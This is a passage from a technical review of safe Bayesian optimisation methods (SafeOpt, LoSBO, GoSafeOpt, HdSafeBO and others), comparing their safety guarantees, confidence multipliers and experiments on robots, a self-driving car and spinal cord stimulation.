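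The later formula, B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), gives the multiplier directly, so no further square root is needed. With a noise level of s = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, the multiplier is about 2.2. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents an algorithm that first expands the certified set and only then optimises inside it. Its formula has √2 in place of the 4, which gives a multiplier of about 1.4.

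The information gain γ depends on the kernel, the noise and the number of trials. For trials at a given list of settings, the information is

I = ½ ln det(I + K/s²),

where the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix and K is the table of prior covariances among the settings. With a prior variance of 1 and s = 0.1, one trial carries 2.31 units of information. A second trial at the same setting adds only 0.34, because the first has already removed most of the uncertainty there. A second trial at an uncorrelated setting adds another 2.31. The gain γ is the largest value of I that any placement of the trials could achieve. A kernel with a short length-scale treats more settings as nearly independent, which raises γ. It therefore slows expansion twice over, since each trial also tells the learner less about neighbouring settings.

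The drop from 472 to 2.2 overstates the improvement. The theorem behind the later formula, as Fiedler and colleagues state it, requires the Gaussian process to use a noise variance of at least 1, but the true noise variance in the example is 0.01. When the model's noise variance is a hundred times the true value, each trial reduces its standard deviation less, so the 2.2 multiplies a much larger standard deviation.

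Fiedler and colleagues recommend a different formula, derived from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. It replaces γ with I, the information in the trials the learner has actually run, which a computer can calculate from K. It also works with small noise variances. When the assumed noise level matches the real one, the multiplier is B + √(2I + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The table applies each multiplier to one step of the running example. To be sure of certifying 0.7 under L = 2, the learner needs the interval at 0.6 to be no wider than 0.2. The last column gives the number of trials at 0.6 needed to reach that width, ignoring information from other points and keeping the first three multipliers fixed.

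| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | Assumed noise variance | Trials at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Formula from 2010 | 472 | 0.01 | about 223,000 |
| Later formula with 4s | 2.2 | 1 | 483 |
| Formula using actual information | 4.7 | 0.01 | 23 |

The figure for the 2010 formula is still too low, because its multiplier rises with every round. Even the best proven formula needs almost six times as many trials as the rule of thumb.

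### What a multiplier of two leaves out

Setting the multiplier by rule of thumb avoids these drawbacks. Fiedler and colleagues list studies that set it at 2, 3 or 4, and knew of no SafeOpt implementation that had used a proven value. The 2016 paper that states the 472-deviation formula is one of those that used 2.

The test of β = 2 on random functions, described earlier, used 100 noisy measurements in each data set. The average was 2,727 failures in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 3,882, which is close to the largest mathematically possible for that average. The results must therefore have clustered at the extremes, with the interval failing on almost none of the data sets for many functions and on almost all of them for others. An engineer whose function is in the second group can't count on favorable noise to make the interval hold.

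An interval can miss the function somewhere without causing an unsafe trial, so the team also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a valid slope limit, 10 per cent above the steepest slope they found. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included at least one unsafe trial. The average across the functions was 3.95 per cent, which is far too high when a single violation may destroy the machine.

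### The price of honest intervals

Fiedler and colleagues' first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the algorithm unchanged but computes the multiplier from the formula based on actual information. This removes the rule of thumb but still requires a value for B. The second remedy, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), certifies settings without using the Gaussian process. The team compared both with the rule of thumb on the same kind of functions, allowing 20 trials per run. The table reports final performance as the function's value at the recommended setting, scaled so that 0 is the safety threshold and 100 is the function's maximum.

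| Method | Runs that never started (%) | Unsafe runs, average (%) | Unsafe runs, worst function (%) | Final performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

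With the exact norm, which no engineer would know, Real-β-SafeOpt was safe in every run but failed to start in almost a third of them. Doubling B, a modest overestimate given how hard the norm is to judge, raised that share to two thirds. The multiplier is always at least B, so with this experiment's noise settings, the interval after one trial extends about 1.0 to each side of the estimate at the measured setting when B = 10, and about 2.0 when B = 20. If the seed is not that far above the threshold, the first trial certifies nothing new.

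The performance column understates the harm done when the safe set stops growing, because the team drew each starting point from the safe interval around the function's maximum. Even a run that never expanded its safe set could therefore recommend a fairly good setting. If the run had started far down the slope and stalled in the same way, it would have recommended a worse one.

Underestimating B has the opposite effect. Setting it to 2.5 restored the performance of the rule of thumb, but 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, against a nominal limit of 1 per cent. A wrong kernel can also lead to violations, even when the norm is correct. Real-β-SafeOpt again tried unsafe settings when the team made the assumed length-scale four times too long. The paper reports violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but only 943 in 10,000 for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent,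 because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are well above 1 per cent.

### Certifying by slope and noise alone

LoSBO replaces the norm bound with a limit E on the size of any single measurement error. After a trial at x that returns y, it certifies every setting x′ with

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′, so safety is certain, not just probable, if both limits hold. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which certified setting to try next, but a bad model can now only lead to wasted trials. The multiplier becomes an ordinary tuning parameter, which the engineer may change during a run.

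In the running example with L = 2 and E = 0.1, a trial at 0 returns at least 0.9 and so certifies everything up to 0.4. A trial at 0.4 then extends the set to at least 0.6, and one at 0.6 extends it to at least 0.7. LoSBO thus achieves in three trials what SafeOpt with β = 2 achieved in twelve. Part of the gain comes from assuming that the noise never exceeds 0.1, which is stronger than SafeOpt's assumption that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With L = 10, LoSBO would be as stuck at the seed as SafeOpt.

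Fiedler and colleagues consider both limits easier to judge than an RKHS norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that these limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues rule out learning L from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of filling the reachable set, because the proof needs the same model to control both exploration and certification. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, though they met none in their experiments.

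A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, does not use a grid. Each trial certifies a ball around the tested setting with radius (y − E − h)/L, and the algorithm searches these balls for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. A large L still shrinks the balls, but it cannot stop growth merely because the next grid point is too far away.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several safety functions and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and its rate of turn had to stay below 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways jolt of 1 metre. They set the slope bounds from expert knowledge and simulation. In 15 trials with one parameter, the method explored nearly the whole safe range and improved the performance score by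 70 per cent. In a further 13 trials with three parameters, it improved the score by about 28 per cent over a new starting point, and no trial in either set broke a safety limit.

The slope and noise limits still kept the steps short. In the simulations, the turning-rate constraint had a slope limit of 3 and a noise limit of 0.1, with each parameter scaled from 0 to 1. Even a measurement of zero turning would have certified only settings within 0.033 of the measured one under that constraint. Neither the new method nor the older multi-constraint SafeOpt caused any violations in the simulations, so these results give no evidence that the new method is safer in practice.

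On the real car, a communication fault sent false measurements to the optimiser. Menn and colleagues take the safe outcome as a sign of robustness, but LoSBO's proof covers only errors smaller than E, and a false measurement can be off by more than that.

A slope limit can also set a minimum width for the interval. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents CoLSafe, an algorithm that replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance, the bandwidth. CoLSafe needs no norm bound. But f may differ by up to L times the bandwidth between a setting and the measured points in its average, so the error bound never falls below that product, however many trials the learner runs. In the paper's robot-arm experiments, L was 1.75 and the bandwidth was 0.5, so the interval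 always extended at least 0.875 to each side of the estimate.

In simulation, CoLSafe's certified set was larger than SafeOpt's at first but had stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt's set kept growing and was larger after 400 trials. But by the end, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose each new setting, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. Baumann and colleagues caution that the comparison depends on the kernels and parameters. A smaller bandwidth would lower the floor on the interval width, but each average would include fewer measurements.

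### One norm for the whole domain

A single norm bound has to cover the function everywhere, including places where the learner will never run a trial. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at each time step. With a = 0.9999 the state slowly shrinks towards its target, and with a = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. If the reward depends on the distance from the target, a tiny change in a parameter near the border of safety produces an enormous change in reward. The norm of the whole function reflects this steep change even if the function is almost flat where the learner works, so a bound can be too cautious even when it equals the true global norm.

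In this version of SafeOpt, the norm bound B holds the safe set back because it widens the intervals and also replaces the slope limit. For the kernel used in the experiments, B implies a slope limit of about 17B at short distances, so a bound of 25 permits a slope of about 430 on a domain only 1 unit long. Under this kernel, a function of norm 5 can never exceed 5. With a threshold of 0 and B = 25, even a perfectly measured value of 5 would certify only settings within about 0.012 of the measured one.

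Tokmak and colleagues replace the engineer's guess for B with an estimate from data. In each round, a computer generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and calculates their norms. It may discard some of the largest norms, at most about 80 with the paper's settings, and takes the largest remaining one as the bound. A neural network supplies a second estimate that can only raise the bound. As measurements accumulate, they constrain the random functions more and the bound tightens. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two.

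To make the bound local, the algorithm draws several nested cubes around each tested setting and repeats the estimate inside each one. If the function is smooth throughout a cube, the estimated norm is small, the intervals are narrow and the slope bound is low, so the algorithm can certify settings farther away within that cube. Each cube also has its own grid, which can be much finer than a grid over the whole domain.

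In a one-dimensional test on a function of norm 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 explored too cautiously to find the optimum in the trials allowed, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe settings. The local method found the optimum without a violation. The team then adjusted controllers for six simulated machines. SafeOpt hardly explored on two of them, a running robot with six adjustable parameters and a four-legged robot with eight, even with a small norm, because its grid was too coarse. The local method improved all six controllers safely.

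Its guarantee assumes that the norms of the random functions and the norm of the real one are independent draws from the same distribution. The computer builds its functions from kernel bumps with uniformly random positions and weights, and nothing ensures that a real robot's reward resembles them. If the real function has a sharper feature than the random functions usually do, the norm estimate may be too low. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is essentially a Bayesian assumption, a prior belief about which functions are likely, whereas SafeOpt's theorem covers every function that satisfies its norm bound. The proven probability of safety is also lower. The experiments allowed a 10 per cent chance that the norm estimate was too low and a 1 per cent chance that the intervals failed for other reasons, so safety is guaranteed with a probability of about 89 per cent. That figure itself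 holds only with 99 per cent confidence, because the sample of random functions might be unrepresentative.

### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* builds the interval from random functions, so it needs no norm bound, slope limit or multiplier. The engineer chooses a set of basic shapes and a probability distribution for their weights. The computer draws many weighted sums, adjusts each to fit the measurements minus a simulated error, and uses the highest and lowest values at every setting as the confidence bounds. The shapes may include sudden jumps, which would violate any slope limit.

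The number of sampled functions now controls the band's width, as the multiplier did before, because each additional function can widen the band but never narrow it. For a grid of 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 functions to cover the true one with 90 per cent probability, although only 41 of them touched the edges of the band. A refined theory, which bases the requirement on the number of functions that determine the edges, required 674, and the band was narrower over most of the domain.

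The new assumption is that the real function comes from the engineer's chosen distribution and, after each trial, is still distributed like the adjusted samples. The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's because it applies to each round separately. In the hardware test, the method tuned a pendulum controller for 20 rounds without breaking a limit. But the guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 10 per cent in each round, so it provides no useful guarantee for the whole run.

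### Borrowing from related tasks

Data from earlier tasks can supply some of what engineers otherwise have to guess. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hand-picked prior, including the kernel's variance and length-scale, with one learned from data on similar systems, such as the same robot under other conditions. Neural networks represent the prior mean and the kernel. Where the old data are sparse, training pulls the learned prior towards an ordinary Gaussian process to keep it from becoming overconfident.

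A search chooses the variance and length-scale of that fallback process by checking the resulting intervals against the old data. The intervals must contain the true values often enough, and among the choices that pass, narrower intervals are better. On benchmark functions and a high-precision positioning machine, the learned priors reduced the number of trials that existing safe methods needed, without compromising safety. The method assumes that the old functions are representative of the new one, for example because all are independent draws from the same random process. A fault that never occurred on the earlier machines would violate this assumption, and the learner could not detect it before its first trial.

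*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* borrows measurements instead of a prior. Before tuning the tilt of a new mobile-network antenna, the algorithm compares it with other antennas on another parameter, beam width, and finds the one that behaves most like it. It then adds ten data points on tilt from that antenna to the new antenna's model. The weaker the correlation between the two antennas, the less weight the model gives to the borrowed points.

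Across 15 simulated networks, the method reached the best tilt about seven trials sooner than ordinary SafeOpt. In a live network, where one trial can take a day, that would save about a week. Data from the least similar antennas neither helped nor slowed the search.

The borrowed data reduce the need for a good seed, but using them requires assuming that antennas that respond alike to changes in beam width also respond alike to changes in tilt. The norm bound and the multiplier remain as uncertain as before, because the algorithm still fixes β at 2. The authors also tried a length-scale four times as long, and they warn that the resulting narrower intervals encourage exploration but raise the risk of unsafe trials.

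Borrowed points can certify settings far from the seed. In one run on beam width, they created three separate safe regions at the start, and the algorithm explored all three. Without them, the algorithm would have had to certify a path through the settings between the regions.

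## Safe regions separated by unsafe ground

A safe region is disconnected from the seed if every continuous path of settings between them passes through an unsafe one. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, built a small example with one adjustable number a, between −6 and 5. Apart from noise, each time step turns the system's state s into

1.01√|s| − 0.2√|a · s|,

and the state must stay within 0.9 of zero. When a is 0, the state drifts up to about 1.02 and breaks the limit. Any a larger in size than roughly 0.1 keeps the state low enough, and its sign makes no difference. The safe values therefore form two intervals, one on either side of zero, and the best value, −6, is in the left one. A learner whose seeds are all positive could reach it in small steps only by trying the unsafe values around zero.

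Robot arms can have the same problem. An impedance controller makes an arm behave as though springs and dampers were pulling its hand towards a target. Sukhija and colleagues simulated a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm, and tuned two numbers that determine how stiff those springs are. One sets the penalty for being away from the target and the other sets the penalty for effort. A grid search, which they could not have run on a real arm, showed two separate safe regions. SafeOpt started in one and had not entered the other after 200 trials. It barely improved on its starting setting, which was already close to the best in that region.

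### Why a slope limit cannot certify across a gap

Suppose the settings lie on a line, the slope limit L is valid and the confidence intervals contain f. Let x be a certified setting with lower bound ℓ(x), and suppose the slope test certifies another setting x′ at distance r from it:

ℓ(x) − L · r ≥ h.

Now take any setting z between them, at a distance d from x that is smaller than r. Since f can fall by at most L · d on the way from x to z,

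f(z) ≥ ℓ(x) − L · d ≥ ℓ(x) − L · r ≥ h.

So every setting u between x and x′ is safe, meaning f(u) ≥ h.

A chain of certifications cannot cross the unsafe setting u either. If all the seeds are to the left of u, the first setting certified to the right of u would have to be certified from one on the left, which is impossible however many trials the learner runs. A coarse grid does not help, even if all the unsafe settings fall between two grid points, as long as the slope limit holds along the whole line.

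With several parameters, the slope test certifies a ball around x, and the straight line from x to any point in the ball stays inside it. The proof therefore works in any number of dimensions for a single safety function. With several safety functions, the test may rely on a different neighbour for each, so no single straight line is proved safe for all of them. In two or more dimensions, the test can then in principle certify a setting across a gap.

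The gap proof also applies to the norm-based test of Tokmak and colleagues if correlation falls steadily with ordinary distance, because every setting nearer to the measured one than a certified setting also passes. The test also allows only short steps. With a prior variance of 1, a function of norm B never exceeds B, so the test can succeed at a threshold of 0 only within a kernel distance of 1, where the correlation k is at least ½. Under the squared-exponential kernel, k = exp(−d²/2λ²) with length-scale λ, so each step is at most 1.18 length-scales.

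The problem also arises for learners that model the whole system. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that runs only policies that are safe under every model consistent with its data. The paper states that such a learner cannot hope to discover disconnected safe policies, and its guarantee covers only policies that a continuous curve of safe policies links to the certified ones. However, it does not prove that crossing is impossible. If two disconnected policies take the system through similar states and actions, data gathered under one could show that the other is safe.

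### What a Gaussian process can certify at a distance

The gap proof does not cover methods that certify a setting from its own lower confidence bound, such as *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. Certifying a setting this way does not imply that the settings around it are safe. In practice, most of these methods still stay near their seeds. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) explains why for stationary kernels, in which covariance depends only on the displacement between two settings.

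The posterior formulas show why. Take the squared-exponential kernel with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of s = 0.1. Suppose a learner has run N trials, all at least four length-scales away from some setting x. The correlation k between x and each trial is at most 0.00034, and together the trials can lower the variance at x by at most

N · k² / s².

For 100 trials this is about 0.001, so the standard deviation stays above 0.999. Halving the variance at x would take at least 44,000 trials. With a confidence multiplier of 2 and a threshold of 0, the mean at x would have to rise to almost 2 before x could be certified, but the mean depends on the same tiny correlations, so it stays close to 0.

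A narrow gap is less of a barrier because trials on one side may still provide useful information about the other. Li and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Sergeyev and colleagues for gaps where the safety function dips only briefly and slightly below the threshold.

Other kernels, such as the straight-line kernel in the earlier example, can certify settings much farther away. With that kernel, however, there is never an unsafe gap to cross, because a straight line passes through the threshold at most once.

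With a quadratic kernel, a learner can sometimes certify a safe setting on the far side of an unsafe gap. Let f(x) = 4(x − 0.5)² − 0.04, which is negative between 0.4 and 0.6. Any parabola that stays within 0.01 of f at 0, 0.15 and 0.3 must be at least 0.32 at x = 1. A learner that knew f this accurately at those three settings could certify x = 1 as safe without testing any setting above 0.3.

With a periodic kernel, settings one full period apart have a correlation of 1, so measuring at either one gives the same information about both, even if the settings between them are unsafe.

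Li and colleagues use a multi-task kernel, which models the new system together with a related one that engineers have already measured. The earlier measurements, called the source data, may come from a simulation, where unsafe trials do no harm. Suppose the source data establish that the related system's safety function is 2 at some setting, and the correlation between the two systems is ρ. Without any nearby trials on the new system, the model's prediction for its safety function at that setting has mean 2ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). If the lower bound is the mean minus two standard deviations, it is at or above 0 when ρ is at least 0.71. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the method explored several disconnected safe regions and needed less data than the comparison methods.

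Like the straight-line certificate, all of these are only as reliable as the kernel. For example, two systems may behave alike near the seed but differ in a distant region, and no safe trial near the seed can reveal the difference.

### How GoSafe tries a policy it cannot certify

SafeOpt chooses a controller, runs the trial to its end and records the result. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that this treats a safety violation as instantaneous. But a robot passes through a series of states, such as positions and speeds, before it crashes, and a computer that monitors them can switch to another controller in time to prevent the crash.

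GoSafe therefore treats safety as a function of the policy's parameters a and the starting state x₀. The value g(a, x₀) is the lowest safety value that the system reaches at any time when it starts in x₀ and follows a. The certified set now consists of pairs. If (a, x₀) is in the set, a is a backup policy for x₀, because switching to a whenever the system is in that state keeps it safe. With a safety threshold of 0, a new pair (a′, x₀′) enters the set if some certified pair (a, x₀) satisfies

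ℓ(a, x₀) − Lₐ · ‖a − a′‖ − Lₓ · (‖x₀ − x₀′‖ + μ) ≥ 0.

Lₐ bounds how fast safety can change with the policy, and Lₓ bounds how fast it can change with the state. The term μ accounts for the error from rounding states to a grid.

GoSafe begins as ordinary SafeOpt, with the starting state fixed at its usual value. Once this local search has converged to the chosen accuracy, GoSafe also varies the starting state and looks for pairs of policy parameters and starting states that would enlarge the certified set. It does this mainly to collect backups for as many states as possible. Varying the starting state can also get around some gaps in the policy parameters, since a policy that SafeOpt could not reach from the usual starting state may be reachable through other starting states.

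Once the set of pairs stops growing, GoSafe begins a global search. It picks any policy that is not yet certified, starts the system in a state with a known backup and monitors the trial. If the system reaches the border of the states that have backups, GoSafe switches to a backup for the current state and marks the trial as stopped. If the trial ends without a switch, the policy is safe from that starting state. GoSafe then adds the pair to the certified set and resumes the local search from there. The new pair may be separated by a gap from those certified earlier.

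A stopped policy may still be safe, since the system may only have entered a state for which GoSafe had no backup yet. GoSafe keeps a list of stopped trials and makes a policy available again if the set of states with backups later grows to include the state where the trial ended. The order of the stages matters because a global search with few known backups would stop nearly every trial.

Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe at every moment of every trial. The proof assumes an RKHS norm bound, valid slope limits and continuous monitoring of the state.

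Finding the global optimum also requires that the best policy, run from the usual starting state, never takes the system to the border of the largest set of states for which GoSafe can safely learn backups. A safe policy can fail this condition, for example by swinging the robot quickly through states that no certified policy can handle, and GoSafe would then stop it every time.

### GoSafeOpt and the states already visited

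GoSafe must search a grid of states as well as a grid of policies. Sukhija and colleagues consider this impractical for systems with more than about three state variables. Their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, gets its backups from the trials the local search runs anyway.

It relies on the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and policy. Suppose policy a is safe from the usual starting state and its path passes through state xₛ. The rest of the path is also safe, so a is a valid backup for xₛ. The lowest safety value on the rest of the path cannot be below the lowest value on the whole path, so the lower bound ℓ(a) also holds from xₛ. A single trial therefore provides a backup for every state it records.

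During a global trial, GoSafeOpt lets the uncertified policy continue from the current state x only if some recorded pair (a, xₛ) satisfies

ℓ(a) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ),

where Ξ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement. If ℓ(a) is 0.5, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.05, the system may stray up to 0.2 from the recorded state. When no recorded pair passes the test, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin. The switch is in time because the test succeeded at the previous measurement, and its margin already allowed for the movement since then.

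Sukhija and colleagues prove that GoSafeOpt is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. A sufficient condition for finding the global optimum is that some uncertified policy visits only states that pass the test above, and that the reachable safe set grown from this policy contains the optimum. GoSafeOpt thus needs such a policy in the right region, but may never have to try the optimum itself before it is certified.

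They argue that practical systems often meet this condition because good policies tend to visit similar states. Their one-parameter example meets it, since the state settles near 0.32 with a = 5 and near 0.27 with a = −6. Trials on the right therefore already supply backups for the states that the best policy on the left will visit. The condition is less plausible if the best policy moves the system much faster than the known ones do, because speed is usually part of the state.

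The example, in which no trial was unsafe, also shows how the local and global searches depend on each other. GoSafeOpt found the optimum sooner when it ran five local trials at a time instead of ten, because it began looking elsewhere earlier. With one local trial at a time and up to ten global ones, it got stuck at a poor setting.

On the simulated arm, GoSafeOpt reached the second region, and its best setting scored within 0.007 of the best found by the grid search. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe on average, compared with 100 per cent for SafeOpt. All the violations occurred during local search, not while GoSafeOpt was trying uncertified policies. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have similar violations if it started in the second region.

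In a harder simulated task with four parameters, both methods were safe in every trial, and GoSafeOpt again found much better settings. A standard method that discourages unsafe trials without ruling them out did about as well as GoSafeOpt, but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

### Trials on real machines

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven arm rotates horizontally to keep a freely hinged pole upright. They tuned two gains, one for the pole's angle and one for the arm's, and both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. Measurements arrived 50 times a second, whereas 1,000 is typical in robotics.

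GoSafe ran 20 trials of local search and 100 trials to collect backups. It then searched globally, with the starting state fixed to save time. Most of the global trials ended with a switch to the backup, but one led to a second safe region, where GoSafe found slightly better gains than in the first. The pole did not fall in any run. The method without a safety guarantee found similar gains in fewer trials, but it failed 10 times in 28 trials in one run and 7 times in 18 trials in another.

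The evidence that the pendulum's regions are disconnected is indirect. It comes from the fitted model and the stopped trials between the regions, and a stopped trial does not prove that its policy was unsafe.

Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt on a real Franka arm that had to follow a path without hitting a wall. They tuned one stiffness value for each of three directions, on a scale where 1 was the manufacturer's setting and 1.2 was the maximum. Every run began with all three values at 0.6. The computer measured the state 250 times a second and checked 100 times a second whether to switch to a backup.

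In three runs of 50 trials, neither GoSafeOpt nor a version of SafeOpt for larger parameter spaces had an unsafe trial, and GoSafeOpt found a considerably better controller. That controller used the maximum stiffness of 1.2 in two directions and followed the path more closely than the manufacturer's controller. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had disconnected safe regions, so the result is not evidence that GoSafeOpt moved from one safe region to another on the real arm. Its global trials may have reached good settings that slow local expansion would eventually have certified. Reaching them sooner would still be useful with a budget of 50 trials.

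In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) adapted GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. They tuned six gains and treated the gait as a context, so data from one gait could inform the search for another. Each gait still needed its own safe seed. They tuned a trot first and then a crawl, with 50 trials each, and repeated the experiment three times without a violation. The best gains for the trot did not work well for the crawl.

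In simulation, their method did nearly as well as GP-UCB, which broke the safety limits in 4.7 per cent of its trials for the trot and 8 per cent for the crawl. Their method also found better gains than SafeOpt, and sooner. They ran only their own method on the real robot, so those trials show that it can tune a fast-moving machine safely, but not whether it entered a region that SafeOpt would have missed.

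### What a rescue requires

Trying an uncertified policy is safe only if the computer can observe the state, has time to act and has a backup that works.

The computer must observe everything that determines what the system does next. If an arm is carrying an unknown load, the same position and speed can lead to different outcomes, and a backup that worked without the load may fail. Measurement error is easier to handle. Sukhija and colleagues add a margin for it to Ξ, which causes earlier switches and slightly lowers the probability of safety.

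The available time depends on how far the system can move between measurements. In the earlier calculation, with a lower bound of 0.5 and an Lₓ of 2, a value of Ξ above 0.25 would trigger the backup at the start of the trial and make global search impossible. If an engineer sets Ξ too low, the backup may take over too late. Sukhija and colleagues say that Ξ can be hard to estimate, and suggest estimating it from trials with the safe seed policy or from a simulation.

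The backup has to work from whatever state the uncertified policy leaves the system in. If no earlier trial has visited that exact state, this depends on the slope limit Lₓ. In practice, the GoSafeOpt experiments used a kernel to measure how close a state was to recorded ones, and the engineers had to choose the kernel's length-scales. Widmer and colleagues warn that a bad choice can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it altogether.

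GoSafeOpt's proof covers limits that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance from a wall, but not limits on a total, such as the heat that builds up over a trial. The uncertified policy and the backup might each stay below such a total limit on their own but exceed it together.

A single drug dose fails these requirements. Once a patient has swallowed a tablet, the doctor cannot lower the dose, and harm may appear only after the drug has been absorbed. Even with close monitoring, there may be no treatment that reliably reverses the effect. Without such a backup, the first dose beyond the gap risks harming the patient. A slow infusion that a nurse can stop is closer to the robot's situation, if the drug wears off quickly or has a dependable antidote.

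Where backups exist, they are useful for more than tuning a few gains. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that treats an episode as finished as soon as its backup policy takes over.

### Seeds in several regions

The simplest way to reach two safe regions separated by a gap is to include a safe setting from each in the seed set. SafeOpt can then expand both regions, and its guarantee covers everything reachable from either seed. This needs no monitoring or backup, so it also works for one-shot decisions.

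But someone has to know that the second region exists and identify a setting in it that is certainly safe. Li and colleagues consider this reliance on experts an obstacle to using safe learning in practice, and their multi-task method is meant to reduce it by using data from a related system. In the mobile-network study described earlier, borrowed data likewise made three separate regions available before the first trial.

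### Accepting a weaker guarantee

An algorithm can also reach separate safe regions if it stops requiring near-certainty of safety. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) does this with HdSafeBO, an algorithm for problems with hundreds or thousands of parameters. In the paper's 1,000-parameter test, SafeOpt could not expand from its starting points.

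HdSafeBO allows a trial at x if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0,

where μ and σ describe the safety function g and the threshold is 0. When β is positive, this is the optimistic bound. Far from the data, μ is close to 0 and σ is close to 1, so unexplored settings pass the test, including those beyond a gap. HdSafeBO does not search all of them at once. It looks within a box around the best safe setting found so far, doubles the sides of the box after a run of successes and halves them after a run of failures.

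The guarantee assumes that g is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and that the measurement noise is Gaussian. The user chooses a probability α and sets β so that Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, where Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most β. Then at every step t and for every setting x,

Pr(g(x) ≥ μₜ₋₁(x) + βσₜ₋₁(x)) ≥ α.

HdSafeBO tries only settings where the right-hand side of the inner inequality is at least 0, so each trial is safe with probability at least α.

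| Guaranteed probability that a trial is safe | Largest β allowed |
|---|---|
| 99% | −2.33 |
| 90% | −1.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 16% | 1 |
| 2.3% | 2 |

HdSafeBO can give a guarantee above 50 per cent only if β is negative, which makes its test pessimistic. Wei and colleagues used an optimistic setting, β = 2, in all their experiments. With that value, the theorem guarantees only that each trial has at least a 2.3 per cent chance of being safe. The guarantee also applies to each trial separately, whereas SafeOpt's covers the whole run.

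A second theorem limits the total violation V, the sum of the amounts by which unsafe trials fall short of the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected value after T trials is at most

(1 − α) · √(C · T · β′ · γ).

Here C is a constant that depends on the noise, β′ is the square of a conventional confidence multiplier and γ is the information gain. With β = 2, the factor 1 − α is 0.977, so it barely lowers the limit.

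HdSafeBO was much safer in the experiments than these theorems guarantee, but much of the difference is due to the choice of test problems. In the 1,000-parameter test, 81 per cent of its trials were safe, compared with 77 or 78 per cent for five other methods. The safety functions came from a Gaussian process, and the threshold was −0.75. If the prior variance was 1, about 77 per cent of randomly chosen settings would have been safe, so HdSafeBO was only slightly safer than chance.

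Wei and colleagues also used HdSafeBO to choose patterns of spinal cord stimulation that would activate one leg muscle group at a time in a paraplegic patient with an implanted electrode array. They began with 132 patterns from normal clinical practice and ran 504 more trials over a month, 441 of them chosen by the algorithm. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight target muscle groups. The patient and therapists rated three of the algorithm's patterns as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury.

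That is less than 1 per cent of the patterns it chose. But the team had restricted the search to patterns consistent with clinical experience, and therapists supervised every trial. Wei and colleagues warn that on a completely unexplored problem, the algorithm's optimism may lead to more unsafe trials.

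## When the learner must be able to travel and return

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, however different from the last, because switching a drone to another pair of gains only means changing numbers in the controller. A rover has to drive over safe ground to reach each place it measures, and it has to be able to drive on afterwards. A safe place is therefore out of bounds if the rover has no safe way in or no safe way out.

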